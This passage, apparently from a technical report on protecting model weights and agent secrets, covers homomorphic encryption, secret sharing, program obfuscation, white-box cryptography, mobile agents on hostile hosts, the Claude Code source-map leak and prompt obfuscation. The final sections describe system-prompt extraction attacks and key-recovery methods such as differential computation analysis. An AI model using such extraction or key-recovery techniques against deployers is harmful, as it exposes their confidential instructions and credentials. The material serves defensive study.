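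If the owner trained the model from scratch, the attacker has no matching checkpoint to find unless an earlier version of the model has leaked. The attacker could still remove ArrowCloak's shared vector and use the parts of Collapse that separate the masks from the weights, but would be left with columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales. Other clues, such as the way each layer has to fit the next, might reveal the order and scales, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this. The attack on precomputed noise needs no checkpoint, so it threatens a model trained from scratch just as much. Wang and colleagues assume a fine-tuned model because most companies can't afford to train a large one from scratch.

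## Computing on encrypted or divided weights

The disguises in split inference had to take little computation for a TEE to undo, and attackers exploited the structure that made this possible. Two cryptographic methods need no protected hardware and let a host multiply by weights without holding them in readable form. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate on encrypted numbers. Secure multi-party computation divides every number among several machines, none of which can read it alone.

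### A dot product on encrypted numbers

In 2009 Craig Gentry devised the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. Most encrypted language models now use CKKS, a 2017 scheme for approximate arithmetic. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for CKKS, and a version with small whole numbers shows how they work.

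Suppose a customer wants a server to multiply the input (2, 1) by the weights 3 and 5 without seeing the input. He chooses a secret key, $s = 123$, and keeps only the last four digits of every result. To encrypt a number $x$, he picks a random number $a$ and a small error $e$, then calculates

$$b = -a\,s + 100x + e \pmod{10{,}000}$$

The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$. Calculating $as + b$ with the key gives back $100x + e$.

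| Input | Random $a$ | Error $e$ | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,321 | 1 | (4321, 8718) |
| 1 | 2,050 | 1 | (2050, 7951) |

The server multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 5, then adds the results to get (3213, 5909). It never needs the key to do this. The customer calculates 3,213 × 123 + 5,909, keeps the last four digits, 1108, and divides by 100 to get 11.08, close to the correct answer of 11.

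The error prevents anyone who knows what one ciphertext contains from solving directly for the key. Finding the key becomes a form of Learning with Errors, the problem that ArrowCloak's designers tried to base its security on. A thief could still try all 10,000 keys in this example, but real CKKS replaces $a$ and $b$ with polynomials that typically have 65,536 coefficients. One such ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers.

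### What a language model adds

The errors of 1 in the example have already grown to 8, and every further operation adds more. The server can also do only a fixed number of multiplications in a row. Real weights are fractions, so the server has to scale them up too, and a product then carries the factor of 100 twice. After each multiplication, the server divides out one of these factors, which also shrinks the modulus, the number at which results wrap around. Eventually the modulus is too small for another multiplication.

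The server then has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. In essence, it runs decryption under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and produces a ciphertext that has the same contents but allows more multiplications. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) allows 13 multiplications between refreshes. On a GPU, bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds the system needed to run one of a language model's 32 blocks.

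Packing thousands of numbers into a ciphertext saves work, but CKKS can only add or multiply numbers in matching positions, or rotate their order. For the dot product above, a server would multiply (2, 1) by (3, 5) to get (6, 5), rotate a copy to (5, 6), and add the two. CKKS has no built-in matrix multiplication, so a model's large matrices require many such rotations (Shokri and Tsoutsos, *Terrazzo*, 2026).

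The remaining operations are harder still, because a server that can only add and multiply has to approximate exponentials, divisions and square roots with polynomials. CryptoNets, a 2016 system that classified encrypted images of handwritten digits, avoided the problem by using squaring as its activation function. A language model trained in the ordinary way needs closer approximations, and a polynomial that is accurate for some inputs can be far off for others. For example, $1 + x + x^2/2$ gives 2.5 at $x = 1$, where $e^x$ is about 2.72, but 18.5 at $x = 5$, where $e^x$ is about 148. Yu and colleagues found that the approximations of this type used for attention scores in two earlier systems, NEXUS and MOAI, did not suit the wide range of values in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

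A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which uses up more multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a sufficient degree that grows in proportion to the width of the range. A few extreme values inside a model can therefore slow the whole calculation. Park and colleagues reduce these extremes by putting fixed tokens before the prompt to absorb some of them, and by rotating the model's internal coordinates so that one large number becomes many moderate ones. Fan and colleagues use both methods and set the range from sample texts. They add safety margins because an unusual prompt could still produce a value outside the range, where the polynomial may be badly wrong.

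### Who can read the answer

In the example, the customer held the key and the server used the weights 3 and 5 in plain form. Most encrypted language models work this way. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) encrypt the customer's query, and only the customer can read the result. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights confidential from the customer, but the server still holds them in plain form.

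This suits a hospital that wants to use a model on the model owner's server without revealing its patients' records. It does not protect a 70-billion-parameter model that the owner has installed on the hospital's server, because the hospital would hold both the key and the readable weights.

To hide the weights from the host, the owner has to encrypt them under its own key. The host can then multiply the encrypted 3 and 5 by its plain input, using the same arithmetic as before. But the result is also encrypted under the owner's key, so the host cannot read it until the owner decrypts it.

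Suppose the encrypted result is again (3213, 5909). The host can hide the answer from the owner by adding 40, scaled to 4,000, to the second number and sending (3213, 9909). The owner decrypts this to 51.08 and returns 51, and the host subtracts 40 to get 11. The owner must round because the exact value, 5108 when scaled, would give the host the equation $3213\,s + 9909 = 5108$ modulo 10,000, whose only solution is the key.

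The same trick works on the weights. The host can take an encrypted weight of 3, add 40 and send the result to the owner as if it were an answer. The owner decrypts it and returns 43, and the host subtracts 40 to get the weight. An 8-billion-parameter model fills about 244,000 ciphertexts of 32,768 numbers each. If the owner decrypted one ciphertext per token, 1,221 answers of 200 tokens would reveal the whole model. The owner can prevent this by returning only the chosen token, which reveals at most 17 bits because there are about 128,000 possible tokens, but then the owner sees every answer. Alternatively, the owner can demand a mathematical proof that the host calculated the result correctly, but producing such proofs takes even more computation.

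Encrypting the weights also makes the model slower. When only the input is encrypted, most layers multiply plain weights by ciphertexts, and only attention multiplies ciphertexts by each other. With encrypted weights, every layer after the first has to multiply two ciphertexts. In the small example, such a product has the form

$$(a_1 s + b_1)(a_2 s + b_2) = a_1a_2\,s^2 + (a_1b_2 + a_2b_1)\,s + b_1b_2$$

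The result has three parts instead of two, so the server needs an extra step, called key switching, to reduce it to a pair again. Park and colleagues describe both these operations and the matrix methods built on them as needing much more computation. In Cachemir, Llama-3-8B's unencrypted weights already take up hundreds of gigabytes once the server has encoded them as polynomials, compared with 16 GB in an ordinary file. Encrypting them would roughly double the encoded size, because a ciphertext is a pair of polynomials.

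The host could work without the owner's help only if its program contained a way to decrypt the answer but not the weights. Program obfuscation aims to make this possible.

### Dividing a weight between two machines

Secure multi-party computation hides a weight by splitting it into random shares. Suppose all results wrap around at 100, and the owner wants to hide the weight 3. The owner picks 58 at random for machine A and gives machine B 45, since 58 + 45 = 103, which wraps around to 3. A's share could belong to any weight, so no amount of computing power would help A work out the real one.

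If both machines have the input 2, each multiplies its share by 2. A gets 116, which wraps to 16, and B gets 90. The sum is 106, which wraps to 6, the same as 3 × 2. The machines don't need to communicate until they combine their results.

After the first layer, however, the input is also in shares, because anyone who saw the true result could start solving for the weights. The machines then need random numbers prepared in advance. Someone chooses $u$ and $v$, say 4 and 7, and gives A and B random shares of $u$, $v$ and their product, 28. To multiply a weight $w$ by an input $x$, the machines tell each other enough to calculate $w - u$ and $x - v$, which here are −1 and −5. These differences reveal nothing about the weight or the input, because $u$ and $v$ are random and secret. The machines can then use

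$$wx = (w-u)(x-v) + (w-u)\,v + (x-v)\,u + uv$$

Each machine calculates its share of the right-hand side, and the shares add up to 5 − 7 − 20 + 28 = 6.

This protection fails if anyone combines the shares held by A and B. Adding them together recovers every weight, and the owner would see no sign of it. Splitting a model between two computers in the same customer's server room therefore doesn't protect it from that customer. The owner could run one of the machines itself, but would then have to take part in producing every token. Unless the customer refuses to reveal its questions, the owner might as well keep the whole model and answer them over the network. If an independent company runs the second machine, the owner can stay out of the calculation but has to trust that company not to cooperate with the customer.

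Most of these methods also depend on the machines following the protocol. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems for private inference by encryption or secret sharing. They classify four as resisting participants who cheat, and 55 as assuming that participants follow the protocol and at most try to learn from the data they see. A customer who controls the machine can break that assumption by sending false data, as in the attack on precomputed noise.

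Das and colleagues also classify 49 of the 62 systems as protecting both the input and the model. They count a model as protected if its weights are hidden from the user who sends the question. This is weaker protection for model owners than it sounds, because in many systems the server still holds the weights in plain form.

The main drawback of dividing the work is network traffic. Multiplying shares takes one exchange of messages, but activation functions and attention scores need many, each of which must wait for the one before. Some systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrices and shares for everything else. *EncFormer* (2026) estimates that these systems exchange 2 to 64 GB to run BERT-base, which has only about 110 million weights, on one input.

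### Results for language models

The table lists results for models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The figures for PUMA, BumbleBee and SIGMA come from Das and colleagues. TurboFHE, a program from the paper of the same name by You, Yang and colleagues (2026), plans encrypted calculations across several GPUs. The unprotected figure comes from *TensorCommitments* (2026), where an A100 GPU took 10.165 seconds to process 512 tokens.

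| System | Model and hardware | Time | Data exchanged | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B on eight H100s | 25.3 s to read a 128-token prompt | Encrypted input and result | User's input |
| Park and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s | 85 s to read the prompt, then 33 s per token | Encrypted input and result | The last 128 tokens of the input |
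| Cachemir, homomorphic | Llama-3-8B on one A100 | 97 s per token | Encrypted input and result | User's input |
| BumbleBee, combined, two parties | 7 billion weights, on CPUs | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token | Input from the server, weights from the user |
| PUMA, shares, three parties | 7 billion weights, on a 20-gigabit network | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token | Both, if the parties do not collude |
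| SIGMA, shares, two parties and a dealer | 7 to 13 billion weights, on GPUs | 23 to 38 s per token | 12 to 19 GB per token, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys | Both, if nobody colludes |
| *No protection* | Llama-2-13B on one A100 | 0.02 s per token | Text only | Nothing |

These numbers can be compared only roughly. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their collection and found just one in which the published results were directly comparable. SIGMA's time, for example, leaves out the time a trusted dealer needs to make new keys for each run of the model. NEXUS reports 52 seconds per token, less than Cachemir, but that is an average over 32 questions processed together. Das and colleagues put its time for a single question at about 28 minutes per token. Cachemir's figure is the sum of separate measurements of the model's parts. Park and colleagues leave up to 3,968 of their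 4,096 input tokens unencrypted, which works only if the customer can put everything sensitive at the end.

At 97 seconds per token, Cachemir would take 5.4 hours to generate a 200-token answer. The unprotected model, although larger, would take four seconds on the same type of GPU, making Cachemir nearly 5,000 times as slow per token. This is in line with *Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 20 systems based on CKKS and found encrypted inference roughly 10,000 times as slow as ordinary inference.

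The loss of accuracy is small by comparison. Yu and colleagues replaced Llama-3-8B's non-linear functions with their approximations, and the model scored 71.57 per cent on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, compared with 71.32 for the original. Its ability to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles did not change measurably. In TurboFHE, the decrypted output of the last layer differed from the correct values by 0.035 per cent. Al Badawi and colleagues also report high accuracy for models up to this size, but only a fifth of the systems they surveyed run an unmodified standard model and keep the whole prompt encrypted.

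Speed has improved quickly. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 result for Cerium, another multi-GPU system, which took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. TurboFHE took 25.3 seconds with the same number of GPUs, almost 12 times as fast, partly because it used a newer method of calculation. On a single A100 it ran BERT-base in 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds originally reported for the method it used. In slides for a 2026 talk, Park and colleagues claim 15 seconds to the first token and one second for each later one on eight RTX 5090s. The 15-second figure is plausible, since You and colleagues cite 20 seconds on eight similar GPUs for a later version of the same work. One second per token would be 33 times as fast as the figure in the paper, so it needs independent confirmation.

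Although these methods have become faster, Das and colleagues find that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has remained at 13 billion weights since 2024. They leave out a 70-billion-weight model because the system encrypted only part of it. They list a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights separately because it uses only 2.8 billion for each token.

Extrapolating the published measurements with a power law gives estimates for a fully protected 70-billion-parameter model. PUMA would take about 27 minutes per token and BumbleBee about 2.3 hours. SIGMA would take only 115 seconds, but it would also need 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take 20 minutes to transfer on a 9.4-gigabit network. The three systems would exchange between 18 and 58 GB per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes to transfer on a 100-megabit connection. Even at the smaller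 size, PUMA's 2.1 GB would take nearly three minutes per token on such a connection, so dividing the weights between a phone and the owner's server is not a practical way to protect an app.

### Whether encryption is ready for inference

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for AI inference, and that still holds for the services they had in mind. They said the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, while the largest model in the homomorphic results above has 8 billion. A chat service also cannot make its users wait half a minute or more for each token.

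It is less convincing for small jobs that can wait. A hospital sorting short, confidential notes into categories needs the model to read each note once and produce a single label. At about 25 seconds per note on eight H100s, it could process roughly 3,400 notes a day, which is expensive but possible. If the one-second claim holds up, slow conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model would be possible too. Al Badawi and colleagues similarly call the method feasible in principle but still impractical for many uses that involve a waiting person.

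Those improvements do not protect a model owner's weights, however, because TurboFHE, Cachemir and the system by Park and colleagues encrypt only what the user sends. To hide the weights as well, an owner would have to accept slower multiplications and decrypt every answer. Secret sharing can already hide the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from each machine that runs it, but it takes minutes per token and works only if the machines' operators do not collude. A protected GPU is only a few per cent slower than an unprotected one, so most owners will accept its weaknesses instead.

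## Hiding how a program or agent works

Program obfuscation rewrites code so that it behaves as before but nobody can figure out how it works. It needs no special hardware. It could let a host decrypt answers without learning the key. Model owners could use it to hide weights, and companies that sell AI agents (programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks) could use it to hide the instructions and passwords in their software.

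### The ideal of a virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, set three conditions for an obfuscator. The rewritten program must compute the same function as the original. Its size and running time may grow only polynomially, which rules out an exponential increase. It must also be a virtual black box, meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from the code, he could also work out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs:

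$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P} = 1]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $O(P)$ is the obfuscated version of program $P$, and $A$ is any efficient method that uses this code to answer a yes-or-no question about the program. $S$ is an efficient method that is given only the program's size and the ability to query the program. $A$ and $S$ must answer yes with almost the same probability, and the difference $\varepsilon$ must quickly become negligible as programs get larger.

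A model obfuscated this way would reveal nothing about its weights beyond what its answers reveal. But a thief could still copy it, because, as Barak and colleagues note, anyone who has an obfuscated program can reproduce it. A customer could run the scrambled 1.5-billion-parameter model on another machine without seeing its weights. The customer could also query it without limit, since no server would be counting the queries.

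The owner could make copying less useful by building a condition into the program before obfuscating it. For example, the program might answer only questions that the owner's server had signed. The host can delete such a check from an ordinary program but could not find it in a virtual black box. However, the customer would need a connection to the owner for every question.

### Why no method works for every program

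Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this definition for all programs. Their argument starts with two small programs that share two secrets, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each a random string of, say, 128 bits. The first is a lock:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second program, $D$, takes another program as its input, runs it on $\alpha$, and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

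An attacker who has the obfuscated code of both $C$ and $D$ can give the code of $C$ to $D$ as input, without understanding either program. $D$ then outputs 1. If someone had replaced $C$ with a dummy that always outputs 0, $D$ would output 0, so the attacker can tell the real $C$ from the dummy. Scrambling the code more thoroughly doesn't prevent this, because $D$ outputs 1 for any program that behaves like $C$.

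Someone who can only query the two programs has no code to give to $D$. He can try inputs on $C$, but each guess at $\alpha$ has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right. He can also submit his own programs to $D$, but they would have to turn $\alpha$ into $\beta$, and he knows neither. The real lock and the dummy therefore look the same to him, although someone with the code could tell them apart by giving it to $D$.

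Barak and colleagues extend the argument to a single program by joining $C$ and $D$ and adding an input bit that selects which one runs. If the program is written as a circuit, it accepts only inputs of a fixed length, and its obfuscated code may be too long to serve as its own input. Barak and colleagues solve this by having $D$ give out $\alpha$ in encrypted form and carry out single logical operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then run $C$ on the encrypted $\alpha$ one operation at a time.

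The full result is stronger than the example. Barak and colleagues construct a family of programs whose original source code anyone can reconstruct from any equivalent program, although queries alone reveal practically nothing about that code. Every obfuscator fails on this family, even if it has unlimited time, needs to hide only one bit, or may occasionally change the program's answers.

The theorem rules out a universal method, but a particular program might still be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they point to earlier work on hiding point functions, which output 1 for exactly one input. A password check is a point function. It can store a hash instead of the password itself, so someone who reads the code still has to guess the password, as they would at the login screen.

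The outlook is worse for neural networks, because the impossibility result also covers circuits made of a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, provided that problems such as factoring large numbers are as hard as cryptographers believe. A threshold gate is like a crude artificial neuron that switches on when enough of its inputs are on. Under that assumption, no method can turn every neural network into a virtual black box. A model trained to sort customer messages was not built to resist obfuscation, so it might still be possible to hide, but its owner would need a method designed for such models and a proof that the method works.

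### A weaker promise that cryptographers can keep

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to two programs $C_1$ and $C_2$ that have the same size and give the same output for every input. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of the two the owner started with:

$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C_1)) = 1] - \Pr[A(O(C_2)) = 1]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

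For example, one program might calculate $(x + 1)^2$ and the other $x^2 + 2x + 1$, padded to the same size.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which they presented at a conference in 2021, showed how to build such an obfuscator for all circuits. Earlier constructions had relied on mathematical assumptions that their designers made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain and colleagues need only four assumptions, each of which researchers had already studied for other reasons:

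- In certain mathematical groups used for encryption, nobody can efficiently distinguish $g^{xy}$ from a random element after seeing $g^x$ and $g^y$.
- Learning with Errors, the problem behind homomorphic encryption, is hard.
- A related problem is hard in which most of the equations have no error, but the few errors can be of any size.
- There is a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

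Earlier work had shown that the first, second and fourth assumptions would be enough if someone could build a special random-number generator with a partly public seed. The generator's output has to be computable from the secret part of the seed with formulas that multiply at most two secret values together. Jain and colleagues built this generator using the third assumption. They publish the seed of an ordinary generator in disguised form. Removing the disguise leaves so few errors that a short list of corrections prepared in advance can fix the output.

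For a model owner, the difficulty lies in what the definition promises. Take a tiny network with two hidden neurons:

$$y = v_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, w_2 x)$$

Swapping the two neurons does not change the output, and neither does doubling $w_1$ and halving $v_1$. An indistinguishability obfuscator would hide which of these versions the owner trained, but a thief has no reason to care, because they all work equally well.

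Barak and colleagues show how little the definition requires with an extreme example. An obfuscator with unlimited time could list all programs of the right size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function as the original. This hides the original perfectly, since every equivalent program would lead the obfuscator to the same output. But the output is an ordinary, unprotected program. If the original were a language model, the output would be one too, possibly with weights that a thief could read and fine-tune.

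Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, despite its weaker goal, hides a program essentially as well as any other efficient obfuscator, if the owner first pads the program to a sufficient size. If any efficient method can hide a particular model's weights, this one can too. But nobody has shown that such a method exists for a language model, so the owner would be relying on a guarantee that might not protect the weights.

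Such an obfuscator could even help a thief. Barak and colleagues show that it would almost always remove a watermark that leaves the program's behaviour exactly unchanged. A watermark that changes some of the model's answers could survive.

Running time is a separate obstacle. Jain and colleagues prove that the obfuscated program runs in polynomial time, but that can still be too long for practical use. A 1.5-billion-parameter model performs about 1.5 billion multiplications and as many additions for each token. If each pair takes 500 logic gates, one token needs a circuit of 750 billion gates. For illustration, if obfuscation squared the number of steps, which still counts as polynomial, a chip that performed $10^{15}$ steps per second would need almost 18 years per token. The actual slowdown could be smaller, but homomorphic encryption, which leaves the decryption to someone else, already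 makes language models about 10,000 times slower.

### Keys hidden in lookup tables

Since the early 2000s, some software companies have used white-box cryptography without proof that it is secure. It tries to hide a key inside a program that an attacker can read and run. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the best-known early design, for the AES cipher, in 2002. An app that decrypts its own model file could use white-box cryptography to avoid storing the file's key in readable form.

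One step of AES combines a byte $x$ of data with a byte $k$ of the key and looks up the result in a public table $S$. Since $k$ never changes in a given app, the developer can calculate the results for all 256 possible bytes in advance and ship them as a new table:

$$T(x) = S(x \oplus k)$$

The key no longer appears in the program, but anyone can find it by trying the 256 possible values of $k$ until the table matches. Chow and colleagues therefore scramble what goes into each table and what comes out:

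$$T'(x) = g\big(S(f^{-1}(x) \oplus k)\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are secret random rearrangements. The next table undoes $g$, so the final result is correct, but no single table reveals its key byte. Together the tables take up about 770 KB, far less than a language model.

In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi showed how to undo the scrambling by analysing groups of tables together, and recovered the key in about a billion steps of calculation. Their attack depended on knowing how the tables fitted together, which commercial products often made hard to find out by adding further layers of disguise.

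Joppe Bos and colleagues removed this requirement in 2016 with differential computation analysis, a software version of the attack that recovers keys from measurements of a chip's power use. The attacker runs the program on many known inputs, records the memory it reads and writes each time, and then guesses one byte of the key. For each run, the attacker calculates the value one bit inside the cipher would have if the guess were right, and sorts the runs into two groups by that value. If the guess is right, some recorded bits usually differ between the groups more than chance would explain, because the scrambling does not remove every statistical trace. AES with a 128-bit key has 16 key bytes, so there are only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to test. Bos and colleagues extracted keys from many publicly available white-box programs this way, in some cases with fewer than a hundred recorded runs,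 and the attack did not require understanding the code.

Even if nobody could extract the key from the tables, they would do little to protect a model. A thief can copy all 770 KB and use them to decrypt any file the key would. The thief can also let the app decrypt the model and then take the weights from memory. White-box cryptography is more useful when the key itself needs protecting, for example if it opens many other files and an attacker cannot easily reuse the tables.

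### Agents on hostile machines

In the 1990s, computer scientists expected programs to travel across the internet on their owners' behalf. These mobile agents would carry their code and data from one company's machine to the next. Researchers had made progress on protecting the machines from malicious agents, but protecting the agents from malicious machines looked much harder. With the usual designs, a malicious server can see everything inside an agent, so agents "have no hopes of keeping cryptographic keys secret" (Yee, 1997, *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*).

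Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, uses an agent that buys flowers to illustrate the problem. The agent visits several shops, records the lowest price, and pays with electronic money stored in a variable called wallet. A dishonest shop can copy the money, which the agent will detect only when it later tries to spend it. The shop can also replace the name of the cheapest competitor with its own. Or it can leave the code unchanged but run it incorrectly, treating the test "is this price lower?" as true regardless of the prices.

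Sander and Tschudin proposed in 1998 that the agent should carry an encrypted function. The host runs the function on its own data and gets an encrypted result that only the agent's owner can read. This is the same arrangement as encrypting a model's weights under the owner's key. According to Hohl, the method worked only for polynomials and rational functions, and its speed was unknown because nobody had implemented it. Fully homomorphic encryption has since removed the restriction to those functions.

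*Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out that the approach still works only if the code's owner alone learns the result, and argues that otherwise the parties need to place at least minimal trust in someone else. It proposes an independent third party, so that the host can receive its output without special hardware. In *One-Round Secure Computation and Secure Autonomous Mobile Agents*, Cachin, Camenisch and colleagues studied calculations that need one message in each direction. This suits an agent that travels out and comes back, but again only the party that sent the first message learns the output. The method works for a shopping agent that only collects prices and brings them home, but not for an AI assistant, because the person using the host wants to read what the assistant writes.

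Hohl's own proposal from 1998 was less ambitious. It scrambles the agent's code in ways that are hard for programs to analyse, on the assumption that a person will eventually understand it. The agent therefore has an expiry date, after which other machines refuse to deal with it. If the scrambling holds until then, the attacker learns the secrets too late to use them. A year later, Hohl wrote that nobody yet knew whether any scrambling was strong enough, whether anyone could calculate a safe expiry date, or how much the scrambling would slow the agent down.

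A host can attack even a perfectly scrambled agent by running it repeatedly with different inputs. A shop might try one price after another to find the highest the agent will accept. *A Protocol Preventing Blackbox Tests of Mobile Agents* describes a way to prevent this using registries on other, trusted machines. The agent then depends on outside help during its trip, as would an obfuscated model that accepted only signed questions.

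Hohl's 1999 protocol detects tampering without hiding anything. Each host repeats the previous host's calculation from the same starting point and compares the results, which roughly doubles the computation. Two consecutive hosts can collude to avoid detection, and a host can misreport the data it gave the agent. The protocol also cannot detect a host that only reads, for example to copy a prompt or a password, because reading leaves the result unchanged.

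| Approach | What it protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted functions | The agent's function | Only the owner needs to read the result |
| Encrypted functions with a third party | The function, while the host gets an output | The third party does not help the host |
| Time-limited scrambling | Code and data until the expiry date | Analysis takes longer than a known time, and the secrets are worthless afterwards |
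| Checking by the next host | The correctness of the result | Neighbouring hosts do not cooperate, and hosts supply true data |

Model weights do not meet the last condition for time-limited scrambling because a stolen model stays useful for months or years, whereas a password that the owner can replace every few minutes meets it easily.

### What today's agents need to carry

Today's AI agents rarely move between hosts, but their owners ship parts of them to users' machines. A coding agent, for example, has a client program on the user's computer that reads files and runs commands. The client sends text to a language model, usually on the owner's server, and the model replies with the next action. The agent's valuable parts are the client's code, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text), skill files (instructions and scripts for particular tasks),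 credentials for outside tools, and the memory it keeps between sessions.

The owner can decide for each part whether the host needs it at all:

| Part | What has to reach the host | What can stay on the owner's server |
|---|---|---|
| Client code | Code that reads the user's files, runs commands and shows results | Planning, choice of model, billing, and checks on what the user may do |
| System prompt | Nothing, if the model runs on the server | The whole prompt, which the server adds to each request |
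| Skill files | Scripts that must run on the user's machine | Written instructions for the model, and scripts that can run elsewhere |
| Tool credentials | The user's own credentials for local tools | The owner's keys for paid services and databases |
| Memory | Notes about local files, if the user wants them kept there | Anything the owner has learned from other customers |

Moving the system prompt to the server requires no extra messages, because the client already contacts the model there. If the client supplies the prompt, the user can read it in the program or in the data leaving their machine. Network encryption does not prevent this, because the client holds the text before encrypting it.

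Checks belong on the server because users can change the client. If the client tests whether a user has paid for a feature, the user can make the test always succeed. The server also has to treat whatever the client reports as unverified. A user can invent the output of a command or edit the agent's memory, and an agent that trusts either may act on false information.

### A client whose source became public

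Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs partly on users' computers, and at the end of March 2026 its source code became public by accident. *Inside Claude Code* explains that companies shipping closed-source programs of this type normally use a bundler, which combines and scrambles the source files. But version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code back to the original.

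According to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026), the file was 59.8 MB and led to about 512,000 lines of code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, announced the discovery and included a download link. Within hours, others had copied the code to the code-sharing site GitHub, and thousands of developers were studying it. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had accidentally revealed an upcoming model days earlier.

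VentureBeat describes the leak as a serious loss of intellectual property. It saved competitors a great deal of work, because original source code has meaningful names and a clear structure. But the scrambled version was already on every user's computer, and a determined competitor could have reconstructed much of the design from it. Although bundling shortens names and removes comments, it has to keep the instructions complete so that the computer can run them. It also generally leaves the text that the program sends to a model readable.

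The client's code is of limited use without a model to connect it to, and the models it calls run on servers. An owner can limit the damage from a similar mistake by assuming that the client's source will one day be public and keeping credentials and unreleased plans out of it.

### Prompts without words

Someone who inspects the client can't read a system prompt kept on the owner's server, but users can often get the model to repeat it. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) report that people have extracted and published the prompts of thousands of commercial tools, including Microsoft's Bing and Copilot. They consider every existing defence inadequate, so they tried to make the leaked prompt useless instead.

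The method starts with a random prompt and changes it step by step until the model gives nearly the same answers as it does with the original prompt. At each step, the software compares the model's predicted next tokens under both prompts and adjusts the new prompt to reduce the difference. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. For each dataset, the experiments used 640 questions or texts to create the prompts and 160 others to test them.

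In the first version, the new prompt is still text. For "Reply with a pirate accent", the software produced a nonsense string containing the words "Speak pirate tone". Since anyone can guess the original prompt from that, Pape and colleagues tried to make the text less readable, but the model's answers then became less like its answers to the original prompt.

The second version does not use words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by looking it up in a table. Pape and colleagues adjusted these numbers directly, so the finished prompt need not match any entries in that table. They then compared the answers with those from the original prompt. The results table shows similarity scores for a set of factual questions, where higher means more similar.

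| Prompt | Shared words and phrases (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 18.07 | 0.73 |
| Obfuscated text | 33.00 | 0.80 |
| Obfuscated embeddings | 40.32 | 0.82 |
| Original prompt, run a second time | 37.06 | 0.80 |

The last row is below a perfect score because the model chooses its words partly at random. By these measures, the obfuscated embeddings work as well as the original prompt. For the obfuscated text, Pape and colleagues report the best value that each measure reached during the process, which makes the text look slightly better than it is.

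They then attacked the embeddings with 105 questions designed to make a model reveal its instructions. Depending on the prompt, 11 to 26 per cent of the questions recovered at least nine-tenths of the text of an ordinary prompt, but none recovered that much of an obfuscated one. Lowering the threshold to half the text produced one match for the obfuscated prompts, caused by the word "poetic" in an answer that did not refer to the instructions.

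This is good evidence that the method resists the common attack of asking for the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the method resists an attacker who adapts, because the 105 questions came from earlier work on prompts made of words. Such an attacker could collect ordinary answers and write a new prompt that produces similar ones. Most of these tests used short style instructions, such as talking like a pirate, which an attacker could imitate after reading one answer. The method also worked on a longer leaked prompt for a role-playing character, but Pape and colleagues tested only whether the answers stayed similar and did not report attacks on that prompt.

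Pape and colleagues also gave the attacker the model and the obfuscated embeddings. Replacing each embedding with the nearest real token produced mostly nonsense. A stronger attack searched for readable text that had the same effect on the model, and recovered fragments such as "pirate accent" but no complete instructions. Pape and colleagues call it very unrealistic for an attacker to have both the model and the embeddings. That is fair when the model runs on the owner's server, but if the owner installs it on a customer's machine, the customer has both.

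A customer in that position can copy the embeddings and use them with the same model without decoding the prompt, just as a thief can reuse white-box tables without finding the key. Obfuscation would make it harder for him to understand or edit the instructions. It would also make it harder to move them to a different model, because the embeddings only fit the embedding table they were made for. A company that builds its agent on someone else's model can use this method only if that model's provider accepts embeddings as well as text.

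### Credentials that expire or never leave

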